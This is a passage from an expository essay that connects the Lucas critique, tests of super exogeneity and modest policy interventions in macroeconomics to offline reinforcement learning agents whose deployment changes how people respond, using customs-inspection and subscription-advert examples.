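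Lindé examined a test of super exogeneity, a property that the econometricians Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard defined in 1983. Consider an equation that explains household spending by income, and a separate equation that describes how income behaves. Income is weakly exogenous if an economist can estimate the spending equation without modelling income and lose no information by doing so. It is super exogenous if, in addition, the coefficients of the spending equation stay the same when the behaviour of income changes. Hendry and Santos (2010), in *An Automatic Test of Super Exogeneity*, write the additional condition as

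∂φ₁ / ∂φ₂ = 0, for every φ₂ in a class C

where φ₁ contains the coefficients of the spending equation and φ₂ those of the income equation. C is the class of changes that the economist has in mind. It plays the same part as the class of interventions in Hurwicz's definition of "structural". In Lucas's household spending equation, income is not super exogenous, because h changes with the behaviour of income.

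To test whether income is super exogenous, the economist first shows that the income equation changed at some date, then checks whether the spending equation changed too. If it did, income was not super exogenous; otherwise, the relation has held through one change. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) quotes the three econometricians as saying that invariance to all other changes "must remain a conjecture until refuted".

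Even when a relation does change, the Chow test may often fail to detect it. Hendry and Santos simulated two related variables over 100 periods and changed every coefficient after period 75. Some of the intercepts moved by about 100 times the size of a typical random error, far more than any real economy is likely to see. The test, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, detected the change less than 13 per cent of the time. When they changed only the intercepts, by 5 times the size of a typical error, the test detected the change almost every time, even when it lasted for a single period.

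The difference is that the second change moved the long-run averages of the two variables and the first did not. A single variable is enough to show why this matters. Suppose that

x(t) = 1 + 0.5·x(t−1) + a random error

so that x averages 2. If the equation becomes x(t) = 1.6 + 0.2·x(t−1), the average is still 2. Someone who goes on forecasting with the old equation makes an extra error of −0.3 × (x(t−1) − 2), which is small when x is near 2 and is negative about as often as it is positive. If only the intercept changes, from 1 to 1.05, the average rises to 2.1 and every forecast is too low by 0.05. Errors that all point the same way soon become conspicuous.

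Many of the changes that Lucas described are hard to detect. His random income supplement, for example, leaves average income and spending unchanged. Rudebusch left out changes in average inflation, the kind of change that a Chow test detects most easily and that led Estrella and Fuhrer to reject their optimising model.

Stability tests can also indicate a break where there is none. Estrella and Fuhrer found in simulations that a common test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 per cent gave false alarms 17 per cent of the time with 100 observations, so they used other tests.

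### Changes in the size of the errors

Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, found a more specific fault in the earlier studies. The Chow test assumes that the random errors in an equation are equally large before and after the break, but a change in policy can alter the size of the errors as well as the coefficients. American inflation and output became much steadier in the early 1980s.

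In their simulated economy, the central bank raises its interest rate by 0.4 points for each extra point of inflation in the first period and by 1.5 points in the second, apart from a gradual adjustment. Because the first response is weak, expectations of inflation can be self-fulfilling. If people expect more inflation, the real interest rate falls, spending rises, and inflation rises too. This makes inflation more volatile and more persistent. When the bank switches to the stronger response, the standard deviation of inflation drops from 2.17 to 0.72 and its persistence from 0.69 to 0.29, although the aims of households and firms do not change.

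Lubik and Surico ran 20,000 simulations, each with 82 quarters of the first policy and 61 of the second, to match the lengths of the usual American samples. They set the thresholds of their tests to give a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The Chow test detected the break in the inflation equation in 9 per cent of runs and the break in the output equation in 3 per cent. A test of super exogeneity that ignored the change in the errors detected these breaks in 9 and 2 per cent of runs, respectively.

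Part of the trouble is that the Chow test measures any change in the coefficients mainly against the noise of the earlier, more volatile years. The typical error in the inflation equation was 1.55 in the first period and 0.65 in the second, so the first period contributes about 88 per cent of S₁ + S₂ in the test's formula. Lubik and Surico corrected for this by dividing the data from each period by the size of that period's errors. The table gives the detection rates with and without the correction, including rates for longer samples and a milder change in policy.

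| Central bank's response to inflation, before and after | Quarters before and after | Equation | Chow test | Corrected test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 1.5 | 82 and 61 | Output | 3% | 17% |
| 0.4 and 1.5 | 82 and 61 | Inflation | 9% | 45% |
| 0.4 and 1.5 | 150 and 150 | Output | 3% | 12% |
| 0.4 and 1.5 | 150 and 150 | Inflation | 19% | 78% |
| 1.5 and 2.5 | 82 and 61 | Output | 6% | 16% |
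| 1.5 and 2.5 | 82 and 61 | Inflation | 10% | 23% |

An uncorrected test that detects no break is therefore almost worthless as evidence of stability. In the baseline case, it detects no break in 91 per cent of the runs in which the inflation equation has changed and in 95 per cent of those in which it has not. The corrected test is more informative, but it still misses the break more than half the time in samples as long as the American one. For the output equation, even 150 quarters of data on each side of the policy change do not help. Lubik and Surico suggest that the change may have had little effect on that equation.

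Rudebusch had argued that weak tests were unlikely to explain the apparent stability of backward-looking models, because the same tests find breaks in the Fed's policy rule and in several models with optimising households. Lubik and Surico's simulations undermine this argument by showing that a test can be good at finding changes in policy but poor at finding changes in how people respond to it. In the same samples, the Chow test detected the break in the interest rate equation 91 per cent of the time and the break in the inflation equation 9 per cent of the time.

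They then applied both kinds of test to American data from 1960 to 2005. The Chow test found no break in inflation or output. A test that allowed for unequal error variances rejected stability for inflation, output and the interest rate. When they estimated the break dates from the data, they found one break in each equation: the third quarter of 1980 for the Fed's policy, the second quarter of 1981 for inflation and the second quarter of 1983 for output. One would expect this order if the change in policy had caused the other two.

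It is not proof, since other things changed in those years. Some economists attribute the steadier economy to luck, meaning smaller shocks from outside. Lubik and Surico also simulated smaller shocks, which reproduced the fall in volatility but left the persistence of inflation almost unchanged, at 0.30 before and 0.33 after. In the United States, persistence fell sharply. Collard (2002), in *Structural Inference and the Lucas Critique*, also credits policy. Collard's model matches American data from two periods by changing only the central bank's policy, while holding people's preferences and technology constant.

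The remaining disagreement with Rudebusch is mainly about what the Fed did in the 1970s. If its response to inflation was weak enough to make expectations self-fulfilling, the change in policy was large and so was its effect on the inflation equation. If the response was only somewhat weaker than it later became, the effect was smaller and hard to detect. Lubik and Surico's results are consistent with this. When the response rose from 1.5 to 2.5, output stayed about as volatile as before, and even the corrected test found the break in the inflation equation less than a quarter of the time.

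### The flattened Phillips curve

The Phillips curve may be the clearest example of a relation that changed. In recent decades, inflation in many countries has varied much less with unemployment and output than it once did. The economists Michael McLeay and Silvana Tenreyro argued in 2020 that better monetary policy flattened the curve. As Vansteenberghe summarises their argument, the estimated slope depends on the policy that produced the data, and becomes flatter as that policy stabilises inflation more successfully.

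A numerical example, with values chosen only for illustration, shows how this can happen. Suppose that firms always set prices so that

inflation − expected inflation = 0.5 × output gap + u

where u is a shock to costs, such as a jump in the price of oil. At first the central bank ignores these shocks, and the output gap varies because of swings in demand that have nothing to do with u. An economist who fits a line to the data finds a slope of 0.5. Later the bank adopts a policy of damping the swings in demand, so that their variance is 1, and of reducing output by half of each cost shock. If the variance of u is also 1, the fitted slope becomes

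0.5 − 0.5 / (1 + 0.5²) = 0.1

The curve looks five times flatter, although firms set prices exactly as before. The bank now lowers output when costs are high, which hides the effect of output on prices.

Vansteenberghe counts the flattening as a case where the critique is visible in the data, although tests of super exogeneity had failed to detect it. The reduced-form relation certainly changed with the policy. But only the central bank's behaviour changes in the example, so the flattening is weaker evidence for the part of Lucas's argument about how people respond. It is closer to confounding, as with the customs officers who opened suspicious-looking crates, because the bank was reacting to cost shocks that the fitted line leaves out. If a central bank had set some of its past interest rates at random, an economist could use those decisions to recover the 0.5.

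### Whether the deep parameters stay fixed

Lucas's remedy was to estimate the parameters of tastes and technology, which economists call deep parameters. Many central banks now use dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which are built on these parameters and derive the behaviour of the whole economy from the choices of optimising households and firms. If the remedy works, estimates of the deep parameters should be about the same under different policies.

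The parameters that economists treat as fixed in DSGE models often are not. Hurtado's *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique* describes a 2007 study in which Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Juan Rubio-Ramírez estimated a DSGE model while allowing its parameters to drift. The households and firms in the model know that the parameters are changing and may change again. Among the parameters that drifted were those describing how often firms change their prices. Every modern DSGE model contains something similar, usually a fixed probability that a firm can change its price in a given quarter. Economists add this probability to make the model fit the data, and Lucas's argument gives no reason to expect it to stay fixed, since a firm would presumably change its prices more often when inflation is high.

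Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez let only one parameter drift at a time because of computing limits, so a change in one parameter may have shown up as drift in another. They also had no formal test of whether a parameter had changed. Atsushi Inoue and Barbara Rossi developed such a test and applied it to American data from 1959 to 2004. According to Hurtado, they found changes in the parameters of the central bank's policy, but also in most of the parameters in the equations for household spending.

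Hurtado took a standard model that Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters had published in 2007 and estimated it on successive 20-year stretches of American data between 1948 and 2011. Some of the results were:

| Parameter | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a firm's price stays fixed for a quarter | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| Strength of households' spending habits | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| Response of labour supply to the real wage | 0.34 | 2.30 |
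| Capital's share in production | 0.14 | 0.24 |

The first row means that a typical price lasted a little under two quarters in one stretch and almost six in another. The other three rows describe people's preferences and technology, which should not have moved at all. Hurtado counts a parameter as drifting if the 90 per cent intervals around its highest and lowest estimates do not overlap, and this is true of 29 of the model's 36 parameters. This test is too easy to pass because it compares the two most extreme of 45 estimates, which will be some way apart by chance even if nothing has changed. Hurtado presents the exercise as an illustration and leaves the formal evidence to Inoue and Rossi.

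He then asks what would have happened if American policy makers in the early 1970s had used this model instead of a simple Phillips curve. He estimates the model on data from 1948 to 1967, then adds a year at a time, as a central bank would. Each time he calculates the effect of cutting the interest rate by one point. In the first estimate a cut looks attractive, because output rises by twice as much as inflation in the first year and by about 2.5 times as much over three years. The Fed did run an expansionary policy around 1970 to 1972. With data through 1973, the estimated ratio of the output effect to the inflation effect falls to 1 in the first year and 1.4 over three years. The slope of a simple Phillips curve fell in much the same way between 1969 and 1975.

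Most of the change came from a few parameters. Between Hurtado's estimates from data ending in 1970 and those from data ending in 1973, the typical duration of a wage falls from six quarters to four, and the strength of spending habits rises from 0.47 to 0.75. A model that supposedly described fixed preferences would have given policy makers much the same false hope as the old curve. Hurtado does not claim that the expansionary policy caused the shift, since much else was happening in those years. The early estimates may also have been imprecise, but a policy maker would still have acted on them.

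One likely reason for the drift is that the models are wrong in some respect and the parameter estimates absorb the error. Hurtado cites two simulation studies of this. In one, Timothy Cogley and Takeshi Yagihashi simulated an economy in which firms change their prices when doing so is profitable, and fitted a model in which the timing of price changes is random. When they changed the central bank's policy, the estimates of the supposedly fixed parameters changed too, some of them by economically important amounts. These changes did little harm, because the policy that looked best in the wrong model was nearly as good as the policy that was actually best.

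The other study found more serious consequences. Yongsung Chang, Sun-Bin Kim and Frank Schorfheide simulated an economy of many different households, each trying to protect itself against losing income, and fitted a model with one typical household to the simulated data. The estimates of that household's preferences varied considerably with government policy. The model's errors in predicting the effects of a new policy were much larger than its intervals for parameter uncertainty. Like a pessimistic agent's uncertainty set, those intervals allowed only for estimation error.

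None of this makes the older models safe. Estrella and Fuhrer conclude that economists should test every model, whatever theory it comes from, for stability before using it to choose a policy. Hurtado thinks economists should worry less about adding relations that merely fit the data, since no available model is immune to the critique.

### Testing for stability in an agent's record

If the behaviour policy changed while the data were being collected, the designer of a pessimistic agent could run the same kind of test on those data. A pass would be reassuring only if the change was large enough to provoke a response and the test had enough statistical power to detect one.

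Take the version of the customs example in which smuggling rises gradually as inspections fall. Suppose that the agency once cut its inspection rate from 50 to 45 per cent, and that this raised the smuggling rate from 2 to 2.4 per cent. If nobody had responded, the average cost per shipment would have fallen from 0.70 to 0.67. It actually rose to

0.45 + 0.55 × 0.024 × 20 = 0.714

The response therefore turned a saving into a loss. But if the record contained 1,000 shipments at each inspection rate, a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would detect the increase in smuggling only about 9 per cent of the time. To detect it 80 per cent of the time, the agency would need about 21,000 shipments at each rate.

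An agent's record is often far longer than the 143 quarters in Lubik and Surico's simulated histories, so lack of power may be less of a problem than it is for economists. Small or missing changes in policy may be more of one. A company with a billion recorded decisions may have made them all under a single policy, in which case there is no break to test for. If it made a few small changes, the length of the record helps to measure the responses to those changes but provides no direct evidence about a larger one. Estrella and Fuhrer make the same point about economies, where stability across past changes in policy does not guarantee stability under changes that have not yet happened. Rudebusch also limits his reassuring result to policies within historical experience. (Whether an agent can stay safe by keeping its own changes small is a separate question.)

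A designer can use Lubik and Surico's procedure to estimate how likely a test is to detect a response that matters. The designer simulates people whose response is just strong enough to reverse the agent's decision, generates records as long as the real one, and counts how often the test detects the response. In the customs example, a rise in smuggling to about 2.3 per cent would cancel the saving from the cut. With 1,000 shipments at each rate, the test would be positive about 7 per cent of the time after a rise of that size, compared with 5 per cent if smuggling had not changed.

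## Whether small departures from past behaviour are safe

A designer who cannot find out how people will respond to a new policy might still hope to avoid trouble by keeping changes small. A pessimistic agent seems to do this automatically, and economists have a similar argument for trusting their models when a policy change is small. Together these ideas are the strongest defence of the pessimistic agent.

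### The pull towards the behaviour policy

As Steier describes, the penalty a pessimistic agent subtracts from an action's estimated value is smallest for the actions the behaviour policy took most often. Suppose the penalty for an action tried n times is 1/√n, and officials chose A in 9,900 of 10,000 cases and B in the other 100. The penalties are then 0.01 and 0.10, so the agent keeps to A, the officials' usual choice, unless B's average reward is at least 0.09 higher.

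Some researchers regard this pull as a fault. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) finds that a penalty for moving away from the behaviour policy makes learning easier but leaves the new policy too close to the old one to gain much. In an environment that responds to policy, however, staying close might be a protection. If people barely notice the difference between π and μ, then P_π should be close to P_μ, and the guarantee should nearly hold. Rudebusch's simulations are consistent with this, since estimated relations changed little under policies within historical experience.

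### Modest policy interventions

Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, worked out when a change by a central bank does not affect people's beliefs about its policy. In their model, the bank switches at random between a slow policy, under which the money supply grows by about 3 per cent a year on average, and a fast one, under which it grows by about 13 per cent. The slow policy lasts 30 years on average and the fast one 10. People know both policies but not which one is in force. They start out 98 per cent sure that it is the slow one, and update this belief by Bayes' rule as they observe each month's money growth.

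An intervention is a series of shocks, e(1) to e(K), that the bank adds to its usual policy over K months. Its direct effect is what would happen if people's beliefs about the policy stayed the same, and an ordinary forecasting model can calculate it. Any further effect comes from people revising those beliefs, which is the part that concerned Lucas. To judge whether a revision is likely, Leeper and Zha compare the direct effect with its usual size. If c(s) is the effect of a shock s months later, and ordinary shocks have a standard deviation of 1, the measure is

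Z = [ c(0)·e(K) + c(1)·e(K−1) + … + c(K−1)·e(1) ] / √( c(0)² + c(1)² + … + c(K−1)² )

An intervention is modest if the absolute value of Z stays well below 2. Effects of that size are common under the existing policy, so they give people no reason to think the policy has changed.

The table shows some of their simulated effects on output after four years, in units of the usual standard deviation of the direct effect.

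| Monthly shocks | Direct effect (Z) | Effect of changed beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 for 48 months | 3.45 | −3.50 |
| 1/3 for 48 months | 1.61 | −0.63 |
| 8 for 4 months, then none | 0.22 | −0.17 |
| 2/3 for 48 months, with the two policies closer together | 3.32 | −0.06 |

The shocks in the first and third rows add up to the same total, 32. The huge, brief intervention quickly convinces people that the bank has switched policies, but they change their minds once money growth returns to normal. The small, persistent one lowers their belief in the slow policy from 98 to 4 per cent, and their new behaviour cancels the whole direct effect on output. For the last row, Leeper and Zha fitted the two policies to American data, which gave average money growth of 6.4 and 9.4 per cent. Z is still above 3, but beliefs hardly move, so a high Z is a warning rather than proof of a problem. Leeper and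 Zha acknowledge that a low Z can also mislead if people were unsure about the policy to begin with.

They then applied the measure to decisions that the Federal Reserve had faced. In October 1990 some of its officials feared a recession and others feared inflation. The Fed cut its interest rate from 8.20 per cent in September to 6.91 per cent in January. Raising it to 8.95 per cent instead would have been modest, since the largest Z for output, prices or unemployment was 1.49. But it would have raised the forecast chance that output would fall in 1991 from 27 per cent to 53 per cent.

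By contrast, holding the rate at 8.20 per cent for four years would have been far from modest, with a Z of −7.09 for output. Repeating one action can be a big change in the rule. The Fed usually moved the rate as the economy changed, so keeping it fixed would have required larger and larger departures from that policy.

Economists still rely on this argument. Harrison (2014) recommends the same test for simulations of forward guidance, in which a central bank announces what it expects to do with interest rates. Wang (2026), in *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models*, considers forecasts that treat a new path for interest rates as a series of surprises. He finds them most credible for moderate changes over short periods, because a long run of large surprises in one direction suggests that the policy has changed. His method calculates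 the surprises a path would need, so readers can judge how credible the forecast is.

*Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* also appeals to modesty, but its results show how hard it is to combine modesty with optimisation. The paper calculates the best path for American interest rates over eight quarters from the start of 2006. Following that path would have required large surprises for several quarters in a row, and the paper acknowledges that this makes it less credible that the public would keep being surprised. Nothing in an optimiser's search for the best policy keeps it within the modest range.

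### Familiar actions at new frequencies

The pessimistic agent's penalty does not keep it within that range either. The penalty depends on how often an action appears in the record, not on how far the new policy is from the old one. In the inspection example, customs officers opened half of all crates, so the penalties for opening a crate and letting it through were equal and cancelled out. The agent could therefore go straight from opening half to opening none. The penalties also shrink as the record grows. With a hundred times as many cases of A and B, the agent would switch to B for an advantage of only 0.009.

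Making the agent more pessimistic doesn't necessarily help. In experiments reported in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), strengthening the penalty eventually made the agent less successful without bringing its actions closer to the recorded ones. The paper attributes this to a very strong penalty lowering the estimated value of all actions, not just unfamiliar ones. Lowering every value by the same amount leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged.

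Many designers also deliberately let the frequencies of actions change. A density constraint keeps the probabilities of actions near those of the behaviour policy, while a support constraint only forbids actions that the behaviour policy never takes. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains why researchers turned to the looser support constraint. If the behaviour policy was mostly bad, a density constraint keeps the agent mostly bad, even when the data include the best action. *LASER* (2026) is a recent method with a support constraint.

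*Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) describes a support-constrained rule that gives each recorded action a probability proportional to exp(A/α), where A is the action's advantage over the policy's average. A smaller α favours the better actions more strongly. In the customs record, letting a crate through costs 0.40 and opening it costs 1, so the agent lets crates through exp(0.60/α) times as often as it opens them. With α = 1 it opens 35 per cent of crates. With α = 0.5 it opens 23 per cent, which is below the 25 per cent needed to deter smugglers, and the average cost rises from 0.70 to about 6.4. The agent would choose the same inspection rates if the officers had opened 90 per cent of crates, because the rule ignores how often they took each action.

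### What a small step guarantees

A density constraint does at least limit the distance between the two rules. Let d be that distance, measured as the largest difference in any state between the probabilities that π and μ give to any set of actions. Cutting inspections from 50 to 45 per cent, for example, gives d = 0.05. Two assumptions then determine what a step of size d is worth:

1. If nobody responds, the new policy gains at least g per unit of change: V^π(P_μ) − V^μ(P_μ) ≥ g·d.
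2. The environment shifts by at most ε per unit of change, so the distance between P_μ and P_π is at most ε·d.

The agent can estimate g from the old data, and a pessimistic agent will use a cautious estimate. The simulation lemma turns the second assumption into a limit on the loss from people's response, γεd/(1 − γ)². Subtracting this from the gain gives

V^π(P_π) − V^μ(P_μ) ≥ d × [ g − γε / (1 − γ)² ]

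*When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (2026) derives a limit on the loss that is twice as large as the one for rewards between 0 and 1, because it allows negative rewards. In the 0-to-1 case, subtracting ½ from every reward halves the largest absolute value without changing the difference between the two environments, which removes the factor of 2.

With γ = 0.9, the bracket is g − 90ε, so the new policy is guaranteed to help only if g exceeds 90ε. The bracket does not depend on the step size d. A smaller d reduces the possible loss, but also the gain, in the same proportion.

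For example, a subscription service shows adverts in 10 per cent of months. A subscriber brings in 1 in a month with adverts and 0.9 in a month without, and nobody leaves, so each subscriber is worth 9.1. Showing adverts more often would apparently add 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 to that value per unit of change, so g = 1. But subscribers respond to the overall frequency of adverts, and a fraction εd leave each month if the service raises that frequency by d. The table gives the change in a subscriber's value.

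| Increase in months with adverts | Predicted from old data | Actual, ε = 0.01 | Actual, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | +0.010 | +0.002 | −0.006 |
| 10 percentage points | +0.10 | +0.02 | −0.06 |
| 50 percentage points | +0.50 | +0.09 | −0.29 |

Every step helps when ε is 0.01, but raising ε to 0.02 makes every step harmful, with the smallest doing the least harm. A longer horizon makes the condition stricter. With γ = 0.99, the same adverts give g = 10, but the bracket becomes g − 9,900ε, so the largest ε that still guarantees a gain falls from about 0.011 to 0.001.

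The defence can still work if people's response shrinks faster than the step. In Leeper and Zha's simulations, halving the shocks roughly halved the direct effect on output but cut the effect of changed beliefs more than fivefold, from 3.50 to 0.63. If the environment shifts by at most k·d² instead of ε·d, the guaranteed gain when γ = 0.9 is d·(g − 90kd), which is positive for any step smaller than g/(90k). The argument for modest steps therefore depends on people hardly responding to small changes. This is plausible when they have to infer the policy from noisy actions, as in Leeper and Zha's model, but much less so when they already know what has changed.

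Lucas called the hope that behaviour would change only slowly "both false and misleading". In his example of a temporary income tax surcharge, making the surcharge smaller does not reduce the forecast's proportional error. With the same illustrative values as before, a one-year surcharge of X reduces spending by 0.05kX in that year, while the old household spending equation predicts a reduction of 0.335kX. Halving the surcharge halves both figures, so the forecast is still almost 7 times too large. Households respond this way at once, however small the surcharge, because they know how long it will last.

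### Thresholds and multiple equilibria

The first-order result also assumes that people respond gradually, which they do not in the original customs example. Suppose the agency cuts its inspection rate from 50 per cent in steps of two percentage points and checks the results each time. The first twelve steps bring the rate to 26 per cent. Each step saves 0.012 per shipment, exactly as predicted, and no additional shipper smuggles. The thirteenth step raises the smuggling rate from 2 to 40 per cent and the average cost from 0.56 to 6.32, a loss 40 times the earlier savings combined.

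Estimated from the first twelve steps, ε is zero. Across the thirteenth, from 26 to 24 per cent, it is 0.38/0.02 = 19, even though that step is the same size as the one from 50 to 48. A smaller step across the threshold would make ε larger still, so no finite ε works for every step, and the result offers no guarantee there. Wang similarly warns that when an economy's response to policy depends on its current state, repeated interventions can push it into a different state, where the old estimates no longer apply.

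A single policy is sometimes compatible with two different environments. Suppose an agency has 0.6 hours of staff time per shipment, and an officer needs one hour to open a crate and another ten if it contains contraband. If 2 per cent of shippers smuggle, an opened crate takes 1.2 hours on average, so the officers can open half of all crates, which is enough to deter everyone who weighs the odds. If 40 per cent smuggle, an opened crate takes 5 hours on average, so the officers can open only 12 per cent, and smuggling remains profitable. Both situations are self-sustaining with the same staff. P_π then has no single meaning, because the environment depends on history as well as on the policy.

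In this version, a small change can do damage that reversing it will not repair. The agency can cut its staff time to 0.30 hours per shipment before the inspection rate falls to 25 per cent. If it cuts slightly further, smuggling rises sharply. Restoring the original 0.6 hours would then leave the agency at 12 per cent inspection and 40 per cent smuggling. To deter smugglers again, it would need 1.25 hours per shipment, more than twice the original amount.

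### Small steps that add up

Leeper and Zha studied temporary departures from a policy, but an agent normally follows its new policy until somebody replaces it. A permanent change, however small, resembles the persistent shocks in their simulations. About half of ordinary monthly shocks are at least 2/3 of a standard deviation in either direction, so a single shock of that size is unremarkable. But nine of them in a row in the same direction add up to 6 standard deviations, while the sum of nine ordinary shocks has a standard deviation only 3 times that of a single shock. With shocks half as large, the total takes 36 months to become equally unusual.

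The same arithmetic applies to shippers who count inspections. To tell an inspection rate of 50 per cent from one that is lower by d, they need to see roughly 1/d² crates, at which point the difference is twice its standard error. That is 400 crates for a cut of five percentage points and 10,000 for a cut of one point. A smaller cut therefore takes longer to detect, but shippers who pool their observations at a port that handles 1,000 crates a day would still detect the one-point cut in about ten days.

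A series of modest changes can also add up to one that is not modest. In early 1994 the Federal Reserve raised its interest rate by about a percentage point in four months, and then kept raising it. Leeper and Zha assess the moves from February to May and from May to August separately and find both modest, with Z for prices at −0.53 and −0.54. Direct effects add up, so about four such moves in the same direction would bring the combined Z near −2, ignoring differences in timing. Leeper and Zha considered whether people might notice a central bank choosing its policy this way, and found no warning sign when they checked the January 1994 decision with a different measure. But a designer who compares each new policy only with the previous one could miss a large total change. Comparing each with the original behaviour policy would avoid that.

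Retraining after every step does not solve the problem if the agent keeps making the same mistake. Suppose ε is 0.02 and the subscription service lets an agent add adverts to another 5 per cent of months at a time, retraining it on fresh data after each increase. In the new data, some subscribers leave, but at the same rate after months with adverts as after months without. The agent therefore concludes that adverts are harmless and predicts a gain of 0.04 to 0.05 from each increase. The first increase actually lowers a subscriber's value by about a third of 1 per cent, which would be hard to notice in noisy accounts. After 18 increases the service shows adverts every month, and a subscriber is worth 8.61 instead of 9.1.

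The agent stops there because, given the rate at which subscribers now leave, showing adverts every month is the best policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls such a policy performatively stable, meaning it is optimal in the environment its own deployment produces. In the paper's example, some other policy does better than the stable one for every ε above zero, so an agent can settle on the wrong policy even when the environment responds only slightly.

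## Making the uncertainty set depend on the policy

The subscription service's agent filled every month with adverts because it judged each new policy by how subscribers behaved under the current one. One repair is to give a pessimistic agent a separate uncertainty set U(π) for every policy π, containing the environments that might exist once π is in force. The agent's problem becomes

choose the π that maximises min V^π(P), with the minimum over all P in U(π)

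In Lucas's terms, U(π) is an estimate of θ(λ) with a margin of error. If U(π) contains P_π, the worst-case value over U(π) cannot be higher than V^π(P_π), the value the agent will receive. The guarantee then holds even though people respond to the policy. Strictly, U(π) has to contain P_π only for the policy the agent chooses, but the designer does not know in advance which policy that will be.

### What one regime leaves open

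The old record narrows only U(μ), the set for the behaviour policy, unless the designer adds an assumption. In the customs example, the agency has always opened half of all shipments. If its agent assumes nothing about how shippers respond, U contains smuggling rates up to 2.27 per cent for an inspection rate of 50 per cent, but every rate up to 100 per cent for an inspection rate of 49 per cent. Only two policies then have a tolerable worst case. Opening half costs at most 0.73 per shipment, while opening everything costs exactly 1 whatever shippers do, so the agent keeps the old policy.

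Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, state the obstacle formally for programs that sort cases into two classes. The program learns from data collected before anyone uses it, and its use then changes the data. If the change can be arbitrary, no amount of earlier data ensures that the program will come close to the best available one. If the change is linear and the designer knows its form and strength, any problem that is learnable without the change is still learnable with it.

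One of their examples is a program that predicts whether a patient's disease will progress. Bad news causes stress, which makes progression more likely:

new chance = (1 − a) × old chance + a

Suppose that the old chance is 40 per cent and a is 0.4. On the old data, predicting progression would be wrong for 60 per cent of patients. But once doctors pass the prediction on, the chance of progression rises to 64 per cent, so the prediction is wrong for only 36 per cent. The old data give the 40 per cent but contain no evidence about a, which the designer has to get from somewhere else. (The example is also a warning about goals. Predicting remission would be wrong for 40 per cent, so a program rewarded for accuracy would give the bad news and make more patients ill.)

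### Theories of how people respond

Lucas's remedy was to work out people's response to a policy from what they want. Suppose the customs agency knows that a smuggler pays a fine of 3 when caught, and that the gain from a successful shipment is between 0.8 and 1.2. At an inspection rate p, smuggling with a gain of g is profitable only if (1 − p)g is greater than 3p, so p has to be below g/(g + 3). This limit is highest for a gain of 1.2, where it is 28.6 per cent. For any higher inspection rate, U contains only smuggling rates close to the old 2 per cent. The agent can therefore cut inspections to 28.6 per cent and guarantee that the cost is at most about 0.61. The actual cost is 0.57, close to the minimum of 0.55, which occurs at an inspection rate of 25 per cent.

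The theory also has to be right about what shippers believe. If they think the inspection rate is five points lower than it is, those with a gain of 1 start to smuggle and the cost rises to about 6. Economists who follow this approach have also found that their estimates of supposedly fixed preferences drift.

McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, need much less theory. They prove that data from one regime can be enough to predict the effects of a new rule if two conditions hold. First, policy affects people only through the current and expected future values of the policy instrument, such as the interest rate. People then do not care whether a high interest rate comes from the central bank's usual rule or from a departure from it. Second, the economy is linear, so a departure twice as large has twice the effect, whatever the state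 of the economy.

The data must include both surprise departures from the rule and departures that people learned of in advance. The economist looks for a combination of departures that produces the same expected path of interest rates as the new rule would. People would behave the same way in both cases, and the effects of the separate departures add up because the economy is linear.

A small version of the model in which McKay and Wolf explain the result makes the steps clear. The coefficients here are only for illustration, and every quantity is a deviation from its normal level:

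output = expected output next period − (interest rate − expected inflation next period)

inflation = 0.5 × output + expected inflation next period + cost shock

A cost shock of 1 hits the economy in this period and the next, and then everything returns to normal. The bank has always set the interest rate at 2 times inflation. An economist wants to know what would happen if it switched to 6 times inflation. The economist does not know the two equations, but has measured the following effects under the old rule:

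| Event | Interest rate now | Inflation now | Interest rate next period | Inflation next period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost shock | 1.25 | 0.625 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Surprise departure of 1 from the rule now | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Departure of 1 next period, announced now | −0.625 | −0.3125 | 0.5 | −0.25 |

A departure of 1 raises the interest rate by only 0.5 because inflation falls and the old rule then lowers the rate. The economist adds 0.625 times the second row and all of the third row to the first. This gives an interest rate of 0.94 now and 1.5 next period, with inflation of 0.16 and 0.25. The interest rate is 6 times inflation in both periods, as the new rule requires. Someone who knew the equations and solved them with the new rule would get exactly the same numbers.

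An economist could impose the new rule using only surprises, one now and another next period, but people making decisions now would not expect the second. The forecast for inflation now would then be 0.31, twice the correct figure. Leeper and Zha's modest interventions were meant to keep this error small. Wang describes a trade-off between surprises and announced paths, since announced paths are consistent with what people expect but require evidence on more kinds of departure.

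In the customs agency's record, inspections vary only in ways that shippers could not foresee. When officers leave a crate shut at random, its shipper finds out too late to put contraband in it. To use McKay and Wolf's method, the agency would need data from some months in which it had announced a different inspection rate in advance. Even these data could be misleading, because shippers in the original example do not respond linearly to the inspection rate. Months with announced rates of 45 and 40 per cent would show no response, although shippers respond strongly when the rate falls below 25 per cent.

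The two conditions also exclude cases that mattered to Lucas. McKay and Wolf point out that their result fails when the central bank knows things the public does not, because people then treat the bank's decisions as evidence about the economy. Their example is a model Lucas published in 1972. The method is also poorly suited to changes in the inflation target, which alter the economy's normal state, so it cannot settle the old question of whether permanently higher inflation reduces unemployment.

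Another limit is the number of distinct kinds of departure available. An economist would need 40 to reproduce every possible path of interest rates over 40 quarters. McKay and Wolf had two, one with a brief effect on interest rates and one with a more gradual effect. To study how the American economy would react to an investment shock under each new rule, they used the combination of the two that came closest to that rule. The approximation was good for four of the five rules they tried, including a target for total spending in the economy, but poor for a fixed interest rate.

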